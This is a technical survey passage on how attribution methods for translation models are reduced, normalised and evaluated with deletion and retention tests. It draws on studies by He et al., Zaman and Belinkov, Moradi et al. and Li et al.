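Let $a_{jk}$ be the score of dimension $k$ of source token $j$ for one target token, and let $d$ be the number of dimensions. The usual reductions are the signed sum, the mean, the L1 norm and the L2 norm:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{d} a_{jk}, \qquad \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} a_{jk}, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{d} |a_{jk}|, \qquad \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{d} a_{jk}^2}$$

The signed sum and the mean always give the same ranking, because $d$ is the same for every token. The norms can give a different one, as these invented scores for three tokens with four dimensions show:

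| Token | Scores | Signed sum | L1 norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5, −0.4, 0.3, −0.4 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.81 |
| Q | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| R | −0.3, −0.3, −0.3, −0.3 | −1.2 | 1.2 | 0.60 |

The signed sum puts Q first, and both norms put P first. The absolute value of the signed sum would put R first.

A norm discards the sign, so the norms rank token R above token Q even though R lowered the probability of the target token, perhaps because it made a different translation more likely. If R's scores are accurate, deleting R would make the target token more likely, which counts against a method in a deletion test. Deleting Q would make the target token less likely.

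Positive and negative scores can cancel in a signed sum, as they do for token P. In a linear model, P's score of zero would be exact, since setting its embedding to zero would leave the output unchanged. In a nonlinear model the scores are only estimates, and small errors matter when large positive and negative scores nearly cancel. If the positive scores add up to 10 and the negative ones to −9.5, the signed sum is 0.5. A 5% error in the positive total would then double the sum or reduce it to zero.

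For gradient-times-input, the signed sum is the dot product of the embedding $e_j$ and its gradient $g_j$:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{d} e_{jk}\, g_{jk} = \lVert e_j \rVert \, \lVert g_j \rVert \cos\theta_j$$

If the two vectors pointed in unrelated directions in 512 dimensions, their cosine would typically have a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{512} \approx 0.04$ and could be positive or negative. Real embeddings and gradients are not random, but large positive and negative terms could still mostly cancel, leaving a small signed sum.

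Saliency takes absolute values before the reduction, so positive and negative values do not cancel. The mean is then proportional to the L1 norm of the gradient, so the choice between a mean and an L2 norm matters less. The two can still rank tokens differently, because the L2 norm gives more weight to scores concentrated in a few dimensions. For example, scores of (0.9, 0, 0, 0) have a smaller L1 norm than (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3), at 0.9 against 1.2, but a larger L2 norm, at 0.9 against 0.6.

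Only the signed sum preserves completeness, so a researcher who wants to check the total has to do it before taking a norm.

### Merging word pieces

Suppose a model splits one word into three pieces that score 0.2 each and leaves another word whole with a score of 0.4. Adding the pieces' scores ranks the split word first with 0.6, while taking their mean or maximum ranks it second with 0.2.

With norms, the order of the steps also affects a word's score. If a word's two pieces have the vectors (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0), adding the vectors and then taking the norm gives the word a score of 0, while taking the norms and then adding them gives it a score of 1. Inseq's guide *Attributing Multilingual MT Models* loads a separate tool for merging word pieces, so researchers using Inseq can compare methods on either pieces or whole words.

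The choice between subword pieces and whole words also affects what the deletion test removes. Deleting one piece leaves a fragment that the model may treat as a different word, while deleting a whole word may remove several tokens at once. Comparing methods at the top 10% is fair only if they all rank the same units.

### Combining the target tokens

The next step turns the columns of the attribution map into one score per source token. The simplest way is to add them up, but a column with large numbers can then decide the ranking by itself. Take three source tokens, A, B and C, and two target words:

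| Source token | First target word | Second target word | Raw sum | Sum after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.1 | 6.1 | 0.7 |
| B | 3 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| C | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

A ranks first by raw sum. Normalising divides each column by its total, so the first column becomes (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the second stays the same. B then ranks first, with 0.9 against 0.7 for A. A test that deletes one token would remove A under the raw ranking and B under the normalised one, although the attribution method and the model are the same.

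Columns differ in size partly because the model is more certain of some target words than of others. If $z$ is the number that enters the final softmax for the target token and $p$ is the resulting probability, then

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial z} = p(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1 - p$$

When $p$ is 0.99, the slopes of the probability and the log probability are both about 0.01, so the word adds little to a raw sum. When $p$ is 0.01, the slope of the probability is still about 0.01, but the slope of the log probability is 0.99. Raw sums of log-probability gradients therefore give the most weight to words with low probability under the model. If the target is a human reference translation, these may be words the model would never have produced. Inseq lets users choose the output function, so this weighting can differ between two studies that both use it.

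There is a good argument for raw sums when the test measures the log probability of a fixed translation. The log probability of the whole translation is the sum over its tokens, so the gradients add up in the same way:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)}{\partial e_i} = \frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial e_i}$$

With signed scores, adding the columns of gradient-times-input or integrated gradients gives the method's scores for the whole translation. This does not work for saliency, because it takes absolute values in each column before the columns are added. Normalising suits BLEU or chrF better, because these metrics do not depend on the model's confidence in a word.

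Signed scores also need a different normalisation. The column (0.5, −0.4, −0.05) adds up to 0.05, and dividing by that total gives (10, −8, −1), whose values would be far larger than those in other columns. Dividing by a negative total would reverse the order of the tokens. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values, 0.95 here, avoids both problems.

### How much the reduction changes the results

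Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, varied the reduction while keeping the models and data the same. Their task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, on English examples with three random seeds each. They compared eight attribution methods, including saliency, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients, but not DeepLIFT or GradientShap.

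Their main measure builds on Jacovi and Goldberg's principle that a method is unfaithful if it explains similar inputs and outputs differently. A sentence and its translation serve as the similar inputs. An alignment tool matches the words of the two versions, and each English word receives the total score of the foreign words matched to it. The English "8pm", for example, receives the scores of the German *20* and *Uhr*. The measure is the average rank correlation between the English scores $w_{\text{en}}$ and the matched scores $\bar{w}_c$, over $M$ examples and four languages $c$ (Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French):

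$$\rho = \frac{1}{4M} \sum_{c} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \operatorname{Spearman}\left(w_{\text{en}}^{(i)},\, \bar{w}_c^{(i)}\right)$$

They also ran deletion and retention tests on the English data. These are the results for the model's top predicted class. Higher is better for agreement and deletion, and lower is better for retention:

| Method | Reduction | Cross-lingual agreement | Deletion | Retention |
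|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | Mean | 0.568 | 0.308 | 0.259 |
| Saliency | L2 norm | 0.566 | 0.316 | 0.264 |
| Gradient-times-input | Mean | 0.059 | 0.295 | 0.281 |
| Gradient-times-input | L2 norm | 0.720 | 0.315 | 0.248 |
| Integrated gradients | Mean | 0.188 | 0.304 | 0.286 |
| Integrated gradients | L2 norm | 0.610 | 0.310 | 0.267 |

The choice of reduction reverses the order of the three methods on cross-lingual agreement. Saliency is well ahead of the others with the mean but last with the L2 norm, while gradient-times-input moves from last to first. Saliency's score hardly changes, which Zaman and Belinkov attribute to its absolute values. The L2 norm also brings the scores closer to the words people highlighted, raising gradient-times-input from 0.395 to 0.651 on a scale from 0 to 1 and leaving saliency at 0.653.

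The deletion results are much closer, with the L2 norm ahead for all three methods by at most 0.020. When Zaman and Belinkov explained the model's loss instead of its top prediction, gradient-times-input did better on deletion with the mean than with the L2 norm (0.307 against 0.298). Integrated gradients with the mean also had the best retention score of any method (0.231, against 0.280 with the L2 norm). The case for the L2 norm therefore depends mostly on cross-lingual agreement and human highlights.

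Zaman and Belinkov argue that the removal tests fail to separate the methods because sentences with missing words are unlike the training data and add noise. Their own results suggest another explanation, that cross-lingual agreement partly measures something other than faithfulness. Layer activation scores words by the activations in one layer, without considering the prediction. With the L2 norm, its cross-lingual agreement was 0.697, second only to gradient-times-input with the same norm, but its retention score was the worst, 0.321. So a method can score words consistently across languages without identifying what the prediction depended on.

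Low agreement may also occur because a model relies on different words in different languages, rather than because of a flaw in the method. Average agreement was 0.41 for Spanish and 0.14 for Thai, on which the models were also less accurate.

The study is indirect evidence for translation because its models read several languages but did not translate. They made one prediction per example, so there were no target positions to combine. The study does show that comparing one method's signed mean with another method's norm may mostly measure the effect of the reduction. The signed version may also be weak in translation, since signed gradient-times-input did poorly in a translation test that kept only the highest-ranked tokens.

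### Default settings in Inseq and Captum

Nourbakhsh and colleagues extracted the maps for all five methods with Inseq. The module for Inseq's *gradient attribution* passes the calculations to Captum and sets no number of steps, number of samples or noise level itself. Unless a researcher changes them, Captum's defaults for integrated gradients and GradientShap apply:

| Setting | Captum | Inseq |
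|---|---|---|
| Baseline for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | Zero | The unknown-word token at every position except the end-of-sentence token |
| Baseline for GradientShap | None, so the user must supply one or more | The same as for the other two methods |
| Steps for integrated gradients | 50 | 50 |
| Samples for GradientShap | 5 | 5 |
| Noise for GradientShap | 0 | 0 |

The unknown-word token stands for text outside the model's vocabulary. If a model has no such token, Inseq uses the padding token, which normally fills the space after short sentences. When a GitHub user asked how to set a different baseline, an Inseq developer said the library did not support this and suggested editing the source code to try a baseline of zeros.

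By default, Inseq starts integrated gradients from a sentence of unknown-word tokens, while gradient-times-input has an implicit baseline of zero. This makes the two methods harder to compare, because a difference in their token rankings may come from the baseline as well as the integration path.

The methods also differ in how they score the end-of-sentence token. Because the default baseline keeps this token, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and GradientShap give it a score of zero unless the user changes the setting. Saliency and gradient-times-input can give it a high score. If it takes up half of a target word's normalised column, the other source tokens share the remaining half, and that target word has less influence on their ranking.

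With the default settings, GradientShap on a single sentence is a rough version of integrated gradients. It uses one baseline and no noise, so the only randomness is in the choice of five points along the path. The earlier three-token example used the same conditions, and five draws produced the wrong ranking about 19% of the time. Interpreto's example for *gradient shap* instead uses 20 samples, a noise level of 0.1 and a baseline of zero, so two studies that both report GradientShap may have computed quite different scores.

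Fifty steps may also be too few for integrated gradients. Captum uses Gauss-Legendre quadrature, which needs fewer points for an accurate result because it spaces them unevenly, but this works best when the gradient changes smoothly along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 evenly spaced steps for their translation system, and Inseq uses 300 in its English–French example.

### DeepLIFT as implemented for transformers

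DeepLIFT differs from an ordinary gradient only where the software replaces the gradient of an operation with one of DeepLIFT's rules. Captum's *algorithms comparison matrix* notes that the library does this for only a small set of nonlinear operations. For a long time it could apply the rules only to modules, the named building blocks of a PyTorch model. It could not detect a softmax or matrix product that the model's code called directly as a function. The current code for Captum also intercepts many of these function calls:

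| Operation in a transformer | Treatment in Captum's current code |
|---|---|
| ReLU and GELU activations | Average slope between baseline and input |
| Product of two activations, including matrix products | Rule that divides the change between both factors |
| Softmax called as a function | Separate rules for its exponential and its division |
| Softmax built as a module | Average slope of each output with respect to its own input |
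| Layer normalisation in a single call | Ordinary gradient |
| Attention in a single combined call | Ordinary gradient |
| SiLU activation, which some models use in place of ReLU | Ordinary gradient |

The rule for products repairs the loss of completeness in attention. For an attention weight that changes from $\alpha'$ to $\alpha$ and a value that changes from $v'$ to $v$, it assigns these contributions to the weight and the value:

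$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\alpha - \alpha')(v + v') \quad \text{and} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}(v - v')(\alpha + \alpha')$$

The contributions add up to exactly $\alpha v - \alpha' v'$. In the earlier numerical example, they become 0.3 and 0.5, which add up to the correct 0.8 instead of 1.4.

The module version of softmax is cruder because it treats each attention weight as if it depended only on its own token's score. If a token's score rises by 0.01 while its weight falls by 0.3 because of a competing token, the rule assigns that token a slope of −30.

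A model's DeepLIFT scores therefore depend on how its code is written. DeepLIFT applies its rules for products and softmax when the model computes attention step by step, but uses ordinary gradients when the model does the same calculation in one combined call. The scores also depend on the version of Captum, since older versions used ordinary gradients for every direct function call.

If none of the rules apply, the backward pass returns the ordinary gradient. Captum then multiplies it by the difference between the input and the baseline, as it always does in the last step of DeepLIFT:

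$$a_i = (e_i - e'_i)\, \frac{\partial f(e)}{\partial e_i} = e_i\, \frac{\partial f(e)}{\partial e_i} - e'_i\, \frac{\partial f(e)}{\partial e_i}$$

With a baseline of zero, this is gradient-times-input. In the three-token example, DeepLIFT would then give (0, 0, 0.3) instead of (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) and lose its protection against saturation. With Inseq's default baseline, the two methods differ only by the last term, which is small if the unknown-word token has a small embedding. Missing rules could help explain why DeepLIFT and gradient-times-input scored almost the same in translation tests that train a second model. Like Captum, PyHealth, a library for health-care models, uses ordinary gradients for operations its DeepLIFT rules do not cover.

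Researchers can check for missing rules by using Captum or Inseq to compute the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output. A large gap for DeepLIFT suggests that ordinary gradients were used where the model required special rules. A small gap is less informative, because the module rule for softmax can preserve the total while assigning scores to the wrong tokens.

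## Tests that delete the highest-ranked tokens and measure the loss of translation quality

Of the five methods, only integrated gradients appears to have gone through a full deletion test in translation. In *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance*, He, Tu and colleagues (2019) used it to rank source words, removed up to five of them per sentence and measured how far BLEU fell. Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) had judged the method's attribution maps for translation by eye.

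### The protocol

A deletion test on a translation model has six steps:

1. Translate the source sentence.
2. Compute an attribution map for the translation.
3. Combine the columns of the map into one score per source word and rank the words.
4. Delete the top $k$ words, or replace them with something uninformative.
5. Translate the damaged sentence from scratch.
6. Compare the BLEU score of the new translations with the score after the removal of $k$ random words.

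The result that matters is the extra loss compared with random removal:

$$\text{Extra loss}_k = \text{BLEU}(\text{random } k \text{ removed}) - \text{BLEU}(\text{top } k \text{ removed})$$

If this is close to zero, the ranking is no better than chance, however far BLEU fell.

An English–French example from He and colleagues shows how a map becomes a list of words to delete. Their model translated "It has always taken place." as "Elle a toujours eu lieu." They added up each row of the map and passed the sums through a softmax to get each word's importance:

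| Source word | Elle | a | toujours | eu | lieu | . | Sum | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.27 | −0.20 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.19 | −0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| has | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| always | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| taken | −0.05 | 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.24 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| place | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.45 | −0.06 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
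| . | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 | −0.08 | −0.05 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.15 |

The softmax does not change the order, so "always" comes first and "place" second. Deleting both leaves "It has taken."

As before, the order depends on how the columns are weighted. The column for *lieu* adds up to 0.88 and the column for *Elle* to 0.21, which is partly why "It" comes last even though it has the highest score for *Elle*. If He and colleagues had first divided each column by the sum of its absolute values, "has" would have risen to second and "place" fallen to third, so a two-word test would have deleted a different pair.

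Another problem is that He and colleagues computed the map for the model's own translation, but BLEU compares the new output with a human reference. In the earlier Dutch example, the model wrote *zijn baan* ("his job") and the reference had *haar baan* ("her job"). If deleting "her" made the model write *de baan* ("the job"), the output would change without affecting the number of words that match the reference. BLEU can therefore miss reliance on a source word when the original translation was already wrong. Comparing the new output with the model's original translation would avoid this.

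### Integrated gradients compared with other rankings

He and colleagues trained models on 20.6 million Chinese–English sentence pairs, 35.5 million English–French pairs and 1.9 million English–Japanese pairs, and tested each language pair in both directions. Most of the models were transformers, but for Chinese to English they also tested RNN-Search, an older design that combines a recurrent network with attention.

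The integrated gradients used 300 steps and a baseline of zero embeddings. The maps contain negative scores, so each token's score cannot be the norm of its attribution vector. The models read word pieces, but the description of the method includes no step for merging them into words, so "five words" may sometimes mean five pieces.

They compared this ranking with four simpler ways of choosing words:

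- random words;
- random content words, which are mostly nouns, verbs and adjectives;
- the words that occur most often in the training data, excluding the top 50;
- the words with the highest attention weights in the last layer.

The attention ranking also served as a substitute for a 2017 method by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola that perturbs the input to find related source and target words. He et al. considered that method complicated to implement and its scores very similar to attention scores. They repeated the two random selections ten times and averaged the results.

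Because the way a word is removed can affect the outcome, He and colleagues tried three ways on the Chinese–English transformer. Deletion takes the word out and closes the gap. Masking replaces its embedding with zeros but keeps its position. Grammatical replacement swaps in another word with the same part of speech, which leaves a grammatical but nonsensical sentence. Deletion lowered BLEU the most and replacement the least. They used masking for all later experiments because its effect was in between.

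Integrated gradients produced the largest fall in BLEU with all three. The paper plots BLEU for zero to five removed words, and the text gives these figures:

| Model and direction | Removal | Result for integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, Chinese to English | All three kinds, five words | More than 4.0 BLEU below random removal |
| Transformer, Chinese to English | All three kinds | Around 1 BLEU or more below the attention ranking |
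| Transformer, Chinese to English | Masking, five words | BLEU falls by 55% |
| RNN-Search, Chinese to English | Masking, five words | BLEU falls by 64% |
| Transformer, all three language pairs | Masking, five words | BLEU falls to around half its original value |

The content-word and frequency rankings did only slightly better than random removal, and with masking the frequency ranking did worse than random. Integrated gradients had the largest effect in every language direction, followed by attention and then random removal.

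The 55% fall overstates the effect of masking the top-ranked words, because a large part of it would have happened whichever five words were masked. The Chinese–English transformer scored 23.57 BLEU on a separate sample of 500 sentences. If it started near that score in the deletion test, masking the top five words lowered BLEU by about 13 points, and masking five random words would have lowered it by up to 9.

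The comparison with random removal is still good evidence that integrated gradients finds words the models rely on. The gap of more than 4 BLEU is fairly large, and integrated gradients beat random removal across two architectures and six translation directions. Its lead over attention is less certain, because it is only about 1 BLEU and He and colleagues did not report chrF to confirm it. Masking may also favour integrated gradients, because it replaces words with zero embeddings, which the method also uses as its baseline. This cannot fully explain the lead, since integrated gradients also beat attention when words were deleted or replaced.

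Removing a fixed number of words also makes the test uneven across sentences. Five words are half of a ten-word sentence but an eighth of a forty-word one. In a short sentence, two rankings will often select many of the same words, which narrows the gap between the quality losses they produce. The percentage cut-offs that DeYoung and colleagues used for English classification avoid this problem.

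He and colleagues did not test saliency, gradient-times-input, DeepLIFT or GradientShap. They write that they aimed to show that "some fairly straightforward implementations work well", not to explore every way of using gradients. Their results therefore support choosing integrated gradients over attention and random selection, but not over the other four methods.

A gradient-based method that needs less computation could quite possibly have done as well as integrated gradients. Saliency, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients scored almost the same with the L2 norm in Zaman and Belinkov's deletion test. The models in that test were not translation models, but the result is a reason not to assume that integrated gradients beat attention because of the path from baseline to input. Only step 2 of the protocol depends on the attribution method, so He and colleagues could have tested the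 other four methods with the same models, sentences and removals.

### Removing one word or several

He et al. also compared integrated gradients with a method they call erasure. Erasure masks one source word at a time, translates the sentence again and uses the change in BLEU as that word's score. It is similar to prediction difference but needs a reference translation.

When the test masked a single word, erasure did better than integrated gradients, since it has the same built-in advantage as prediction difference. Erasure's score is useful as an approximate upper limit for a one-word test.

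Integrated gradients did better when the test masked two or more words. He et al. conclude that scores from erasing one word at a time do not generalise well to erasing several together. The same reversal occurred in the three-token example because two of the tokens carried the same information.

Noise in the BLEU scores of single sentences may have contributed. If masking any one of several words reduces unsmoothed BLEU to zero, those words tie for first place, even if one matters more than the others. Erasure based on the probability of a fixed translation would not have this problem, but He and colleagues did not test it.

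Finding the most damaging set of words for certain would require trying every combination. A 20-word sentence has 15,504 possible sets of five words, and each would need its own translation. He et al. call this search computationally infeasible. Their test can therefore show that one ranking is better than another, but not how close either comes to the most damaging set of five.

### Which words integrated gradients ranks highest

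He and colleagues then looked at what kinds of words received high scores. They compared each kind's share of the total importance with its share of the words. In English–Japanese translation, for example, punctuation made up 9.6% of the source words but received 12.0% of the importance, which is 25% more than its share:

| Kind of source word | Chinese to English | English to French | English to Japanese |
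|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | +6% | +4% | −8% |
| Verbs | −3% | −10% | −3% |
| Prepositions | −9% | +10% | +17% |
| Punctuation | −4% | −9% | +25% |
| Words aligned with two or more target words | +68% | +10% | +22% |
| Words aligned with no target word | −15% | −8% | −7% |

These figures help explain why the content-word ranking did poorly. In Chinese–English translation, content words made up 57.9% of the source words and received 59.5% of the importance, so picking content words at random is hardly better than picking any words at random. In English–Japanese translation, their share of the importance was smaller than their share of the words. A person asked to mark the important words would probably choose mostly content words, and the resulting map would be plausible but not especially faithful.

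Punctuation scores surprisingly high in English–Japanese translation. He et al. suggest that it shows where groups of words begin and end, which may help the model reorder the sentence for Japanese. In Jwalapuram's tests of commercial systems, a missing full stop also changed more of the Japanese translations than the German ones. However, He et al. did not remove punctuation separately, so their deletion test supports the English–Japanese ranking as a whole but not the score of any one kind of word.

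The percentages probably understate the differences between words because He and colleagues calculated them after the softmax. In the French example, the sum for "always" is about four times the sum for "It", but the importance of "always" is less than twice that of "It".

Fertility, the number of target words a source word produces, had the clearest relationship with importance. Adding up the columns makes this likely. In the French example, "place" has high scores for both *eu* and *lieu*, which together rank it second. Deleting such a word also tends to lower BLEU more, because several words of the translation depend on it. A ranking by fertility alone might therefore have done well in the deletion test, and it would have been a harder comparison than random content words.

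Fertility could also explain some of the lead over attention. He et al. scored each source word by its largest attention weight for any target word, so a word got no higher score for producing two target words. They chose the maximum because it worked better for attention than the alternative, which suggests that adding up the weights would not have closed the gap.

The deletion test does not evaluate the bottom of the ranking, which He and colleagues checked separately. Ten annotators marked 553 source words, in 178 of 500 sentences, that the Chinese–English transformer had left untranslated or only partly translated. If the model ignored these words, they should have low importance. He and colleagues compared them with the lowest 15% of words in each ranking, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Integrated gradients scored 0.342, erasure 0.192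 and attention 0.119. This is weaker evidence than the fall in BLEU, because all three scores are low and a word can influence a translation without having a visible counterpart in it.

### Changing the attention instead of the sentence

Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, left the source sentence intact and changed the attention weights. Their results show how much a translation depends on the source word with the highest attention weight. They tested only attention, so the results can't be used to rank the five gradient-based methods.

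They trained LSTM models with a single attention head on Czech–English and German–English data. At each step of the translation, they disturbed the attention weights in three ways. The first set the largest weight to zero, the second made all the weights equal, and the third shuffled them so that a different source word had the largest weight. An output token passed a test if it changed. Their measure of faithfulness is the share of tokens that passed:

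$$F(M) = \frac{\text{number of output tokens that change}}{\text{number of output tokens}}$$

| Change to the attention weights | Content words, Czech–English | Function words, Czech–English | Content words, German–English | Function words, German–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weight set to zero | 83% | 46% | 81% | 45% |
| All weights equal | 90% | 48% | 90% | 48% |
| Weights shuffled | 94% | 64% | 93% | 64% |
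| Token changes in all three tests | 78% | 33% | 76% | 32% |

Function words, such as "the" and "of", were much less likely to change than content words. *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar, 2019) had already found almost the same percentages for German–English. In that study, 68% of the output tokens were function words. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the output gives a figure of only about 47% for all output tokens that changed in all three tests.

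The difference matters for deletion tests because the decoder can often predict a function word from the target prefix. No single source word is then crucial, so deleting the top-ranked one would do little harm even if the ranking were perfect. The source as a whole still matters. When the 2019 study set all the attention weights to zero, no content words survived and only 9% of function words did, all of them commas. BLEU counts both kinds of word, so a deletion test based on it combines words that depend heavily on particular source words with words that hardly do.

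Setting an attention weight to zero is a weaker intervention than deleting the word. In the 2019 study, a model translated the German *verfügbar* as "accessible" while attending mostly to *verfügbar*. It still produced "accessible" when the researchers removed all attention from *verfügbar* and gave most of it to *alle* ("all"), the word before it. This shows that the attention weights were a poor explanation, but not that the model didn't need *verfügbar*. The encoder reads the sentence in both directions, so its vector for *alle* can contain information about *verfügbar*. Deleting *verfügbar* would remove that information too.

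The 2019 study measured whether an output token changed, while the deletion protocol measures the loss of translation quality. A change from "accessible" to "available" would count as a full change in the 2019 study, although the translation might be just as good. That study also tested each token in isolation, with the earlier words held fixed, whereas the deletion protocol uses free decoding.

Moradi and colleagues went on to show in 2021 that training can alter how strongly a model depends on its attention. They first trained the models normally and then added a penalty for keeping the original output word probable when the attention is wrong:

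$$\log p(\hat{y} \mid x, c')$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the original output word and $c'$ is the source information that reaches the decoder through the disturbed attention weights. Training lowered this quantity, so log probability was part of the training objective, not the faithfulness measure. The share of function words that changed in all three tests rose from 33% to 82% for Czech–English and from 32% to 86% for German–English. BLEU rose slightly, from 19.68 to 20.4 for Czech–English and from 24.85 to 25.21 for German–English.

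The same kind of explanation can therefore be much more faithful for one model than for another with similar translation quality, so results from the 2019 models of He and colleagues may not apply to other translation systems. Concentrating the attention on fewer words did not have the same benefit, so a map that clearly highlights one or two words is not necessarily more faithful. A separate penalty roughly halved the entropy of the attention weights, a measure of how spread out they are, but the share of Czech–English content words that changed fell from 78% to 73%.

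### Deletion tests on large language models

When a large language model translates, the source sentence is part of a prompt that usually also includes instructions. A deletion test has to remove words only from the source sentence, or it may measure the effect of deleting an instruction. No test of this kind from 2025 or 2026 has been found for saliency, gradient-times-input, DeepLIFT or GradientShap.

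*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) covers the most methods. It runs deletion tests on saliency, gradient-times-input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, alongside attention, value zeroing and random rankings, using Llama and Mistral models. The tasks are sentiment classification and yes/no questions, where the model chooses one of a few answers. A translation contains many words that depend on different parts of the source, so the best method for these tasks may not be the best for translation.

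That work also points out a weakness of tests based on order. Its own method gives many words similar scores, so a little noise can change their ranking and therefore which ones the test removes. The same could happen in translation. In the French example, the scores for "place" and "has" differ by only 0.11, but a two-word test removes one and keeps the other.

The method of removing words may matter more for language models than it did in the tests by He and colleagues. *ICE* (2026) reports deletion tests on text in several languages, with faithfulness scores between 12.0% and 82.7% depending on the model, the language and the method of removal. When other text replaced the deleted words, the scores for Llama 3.1 fell to 35.1% on Hindi and 37.3% on Chinese, which *ICE* classes as "anti-faithful". For GPT-2 on Hindi, the same change raised the score from 65.4% to 68.8%. These tests did not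 involve translation, but they suggest that a test of language-model translators should use more than one method of removal.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaces whole sentences in the prompt with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-ranked, and tracks the probability of the original answer. The faster the probability falls, the more faithful the ranking. This works for questions and mathematics problems with long prompts. In translation the input is often a single sentence, so there would be nothing to rank.

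*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) applies gradient attribution to language models that translate, such as Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 and EuroLLM. It scores combinations of an attention head and a relation between two tokens. To check the scores, it raises the attention on the relation to 0.99 and measures the change in accuracy. This tests whether strengthening a connection helps the model, whereas a deletion test measures whether losing a source word hurts it. A head could do badly on the first test because it already uses the connection fully.

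### Deletion evidence for each method

No known study compares all five methods with a deletion test in translation. The only translation tests found that cover all five train a second model on the attribution maps and do not delete any source words. The table leaves a cell empty where no deletion result has come to light:

| Method | Translation models | Language models used as translators | Other tasks |
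|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | | | Natural language inference (Zaman and Belinkov); sentiment and yes/no questions (*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*) |
| Gradient-times-input | | | The same tests as saliency |
| Integrated gradients | Larger loss of BLEU than random removal or attention in six directions; smaller than erasure for one word, larger for two or more (He and colleagues) | | The same tests as saliency |
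| DeepLIFT | | | Sentiment and yes/no questions, in the same tests as saliency |
| GradientShap | | | Synthetic data, but only for the related expected gradients (Erion and colleagues) |

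## Tests that keep only the highest-ranked tokens

Saliency and gradient-times-input have retention results in translation but no deletion results. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared them with attention and prediction difference on six translation tasks. Saliency did much better than gradient-times-input on all six, and prediction difference did better than both.

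### How the test works

At each position in the translation, the model's context $c_t$ consists of the source sentence and the target prefix. Let $f(c_t)$ be the token the model gives the highest probability. An attribution method scores every token in the context for its contribution to that choice. The test keeps the $k$ highest-scoring source tokens and the $k$ highest-scoring prefix tokens, and measures how well this set, $W_k(c_t)$, predicts $f(c_t)$.

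In the earlier Dutch example, "her" had the highest score for *zijn* among the source tokens, and *verliest* had the highest among the prefix tokens. With $k = 1$, the test would keep only these two tokens and measure the probability of *zijn* given them. Each target token has its own ranking, so the test does not need to combine the columns of the attribution map.

The result is a perplexity, where lower is better. If $Q$ is the model that makes the prediction from the kept tokens and $N$ is the number of target positions, then

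$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N} \sum_{t} \log Q\big(f(c_t) \mid W_k(c_t)\big)\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that $Q$ gives the chosen tokens a typical probability (the geometric mean) of 1 in 10. Perfect prediction gives a perplexity of 1. The German–English model had a target vocabulary of 8,876 tokens, so giving each token an equal probability would give a perplexity of 8,876.

Li and colleagues used two kinds of $Q$. The simpler one is the original translation model with all the other words masked. This requires no further training, but the model was trained only on full contexts, so its predictions from two tokens may be poor whichever tokens are kept.

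The other kind is a proxy, a new model that learns to predict the original model's choices from the kept tokens alone. The ideal score would come from the best possible proxy:

$$\min_{Q} \min_{\theta} \; -\mathbb{E}_{c_t}\left[\log Q\big(f(c_t) \mid W_k(c_t); \theta\big)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the proxy's parameters. Nobody can search every possible model, so Li and colleagues tried three architectures. The feedforward proxy passes the kept words through three fully connected layers. The recurrent proxy reads them with a bidirectional LSTM and uses attention to combine the resulting vectors. The self-attention proxy replaces the LSTM with transformer layers. Li and colleagues trained all three proxies separately for each attribution method, tested them on held-out sentences and took the lowest perplexity.

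The paper calls saliency with an L1 norm "gradient norm" and gradient-times-input with a signed sum "weighted gradient". Both use the gradient of the probability. The log probability would give the same rankings, because its gradient differs only by a positive factor that is the same for every token in the context.

### German–English results

These are the perplexities for a transformer trained on 167,000 German–English sentence pairs, with $k = 1$:

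| Model that makes the prediction | Prediction difference | Saliency (L1 norm) | Attention | Gradient-times-input (signed sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, other words masked | 54.3 | 193.4 | 196.9 | 13,400 |
| Feedforward proxy | 5.8 | 11.3 | 13.9 | 131.2 |
| Recurrent proxy | 5.7 | 10.7 | 13.8 | 126.7 |
| Self-attention proxy | 5.5 | 10.8 | 13.9 | 119.5 |
| Best of the three proxies | 5.5 | 10.7 | 13.8 | 119.5 |

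Changing the proxy made little difference. With the best proxy, the typical probability of the model's choice was 18% for prediction difference, 9% for saliency, 7% for attention and less than 1% for gradient-times-input.

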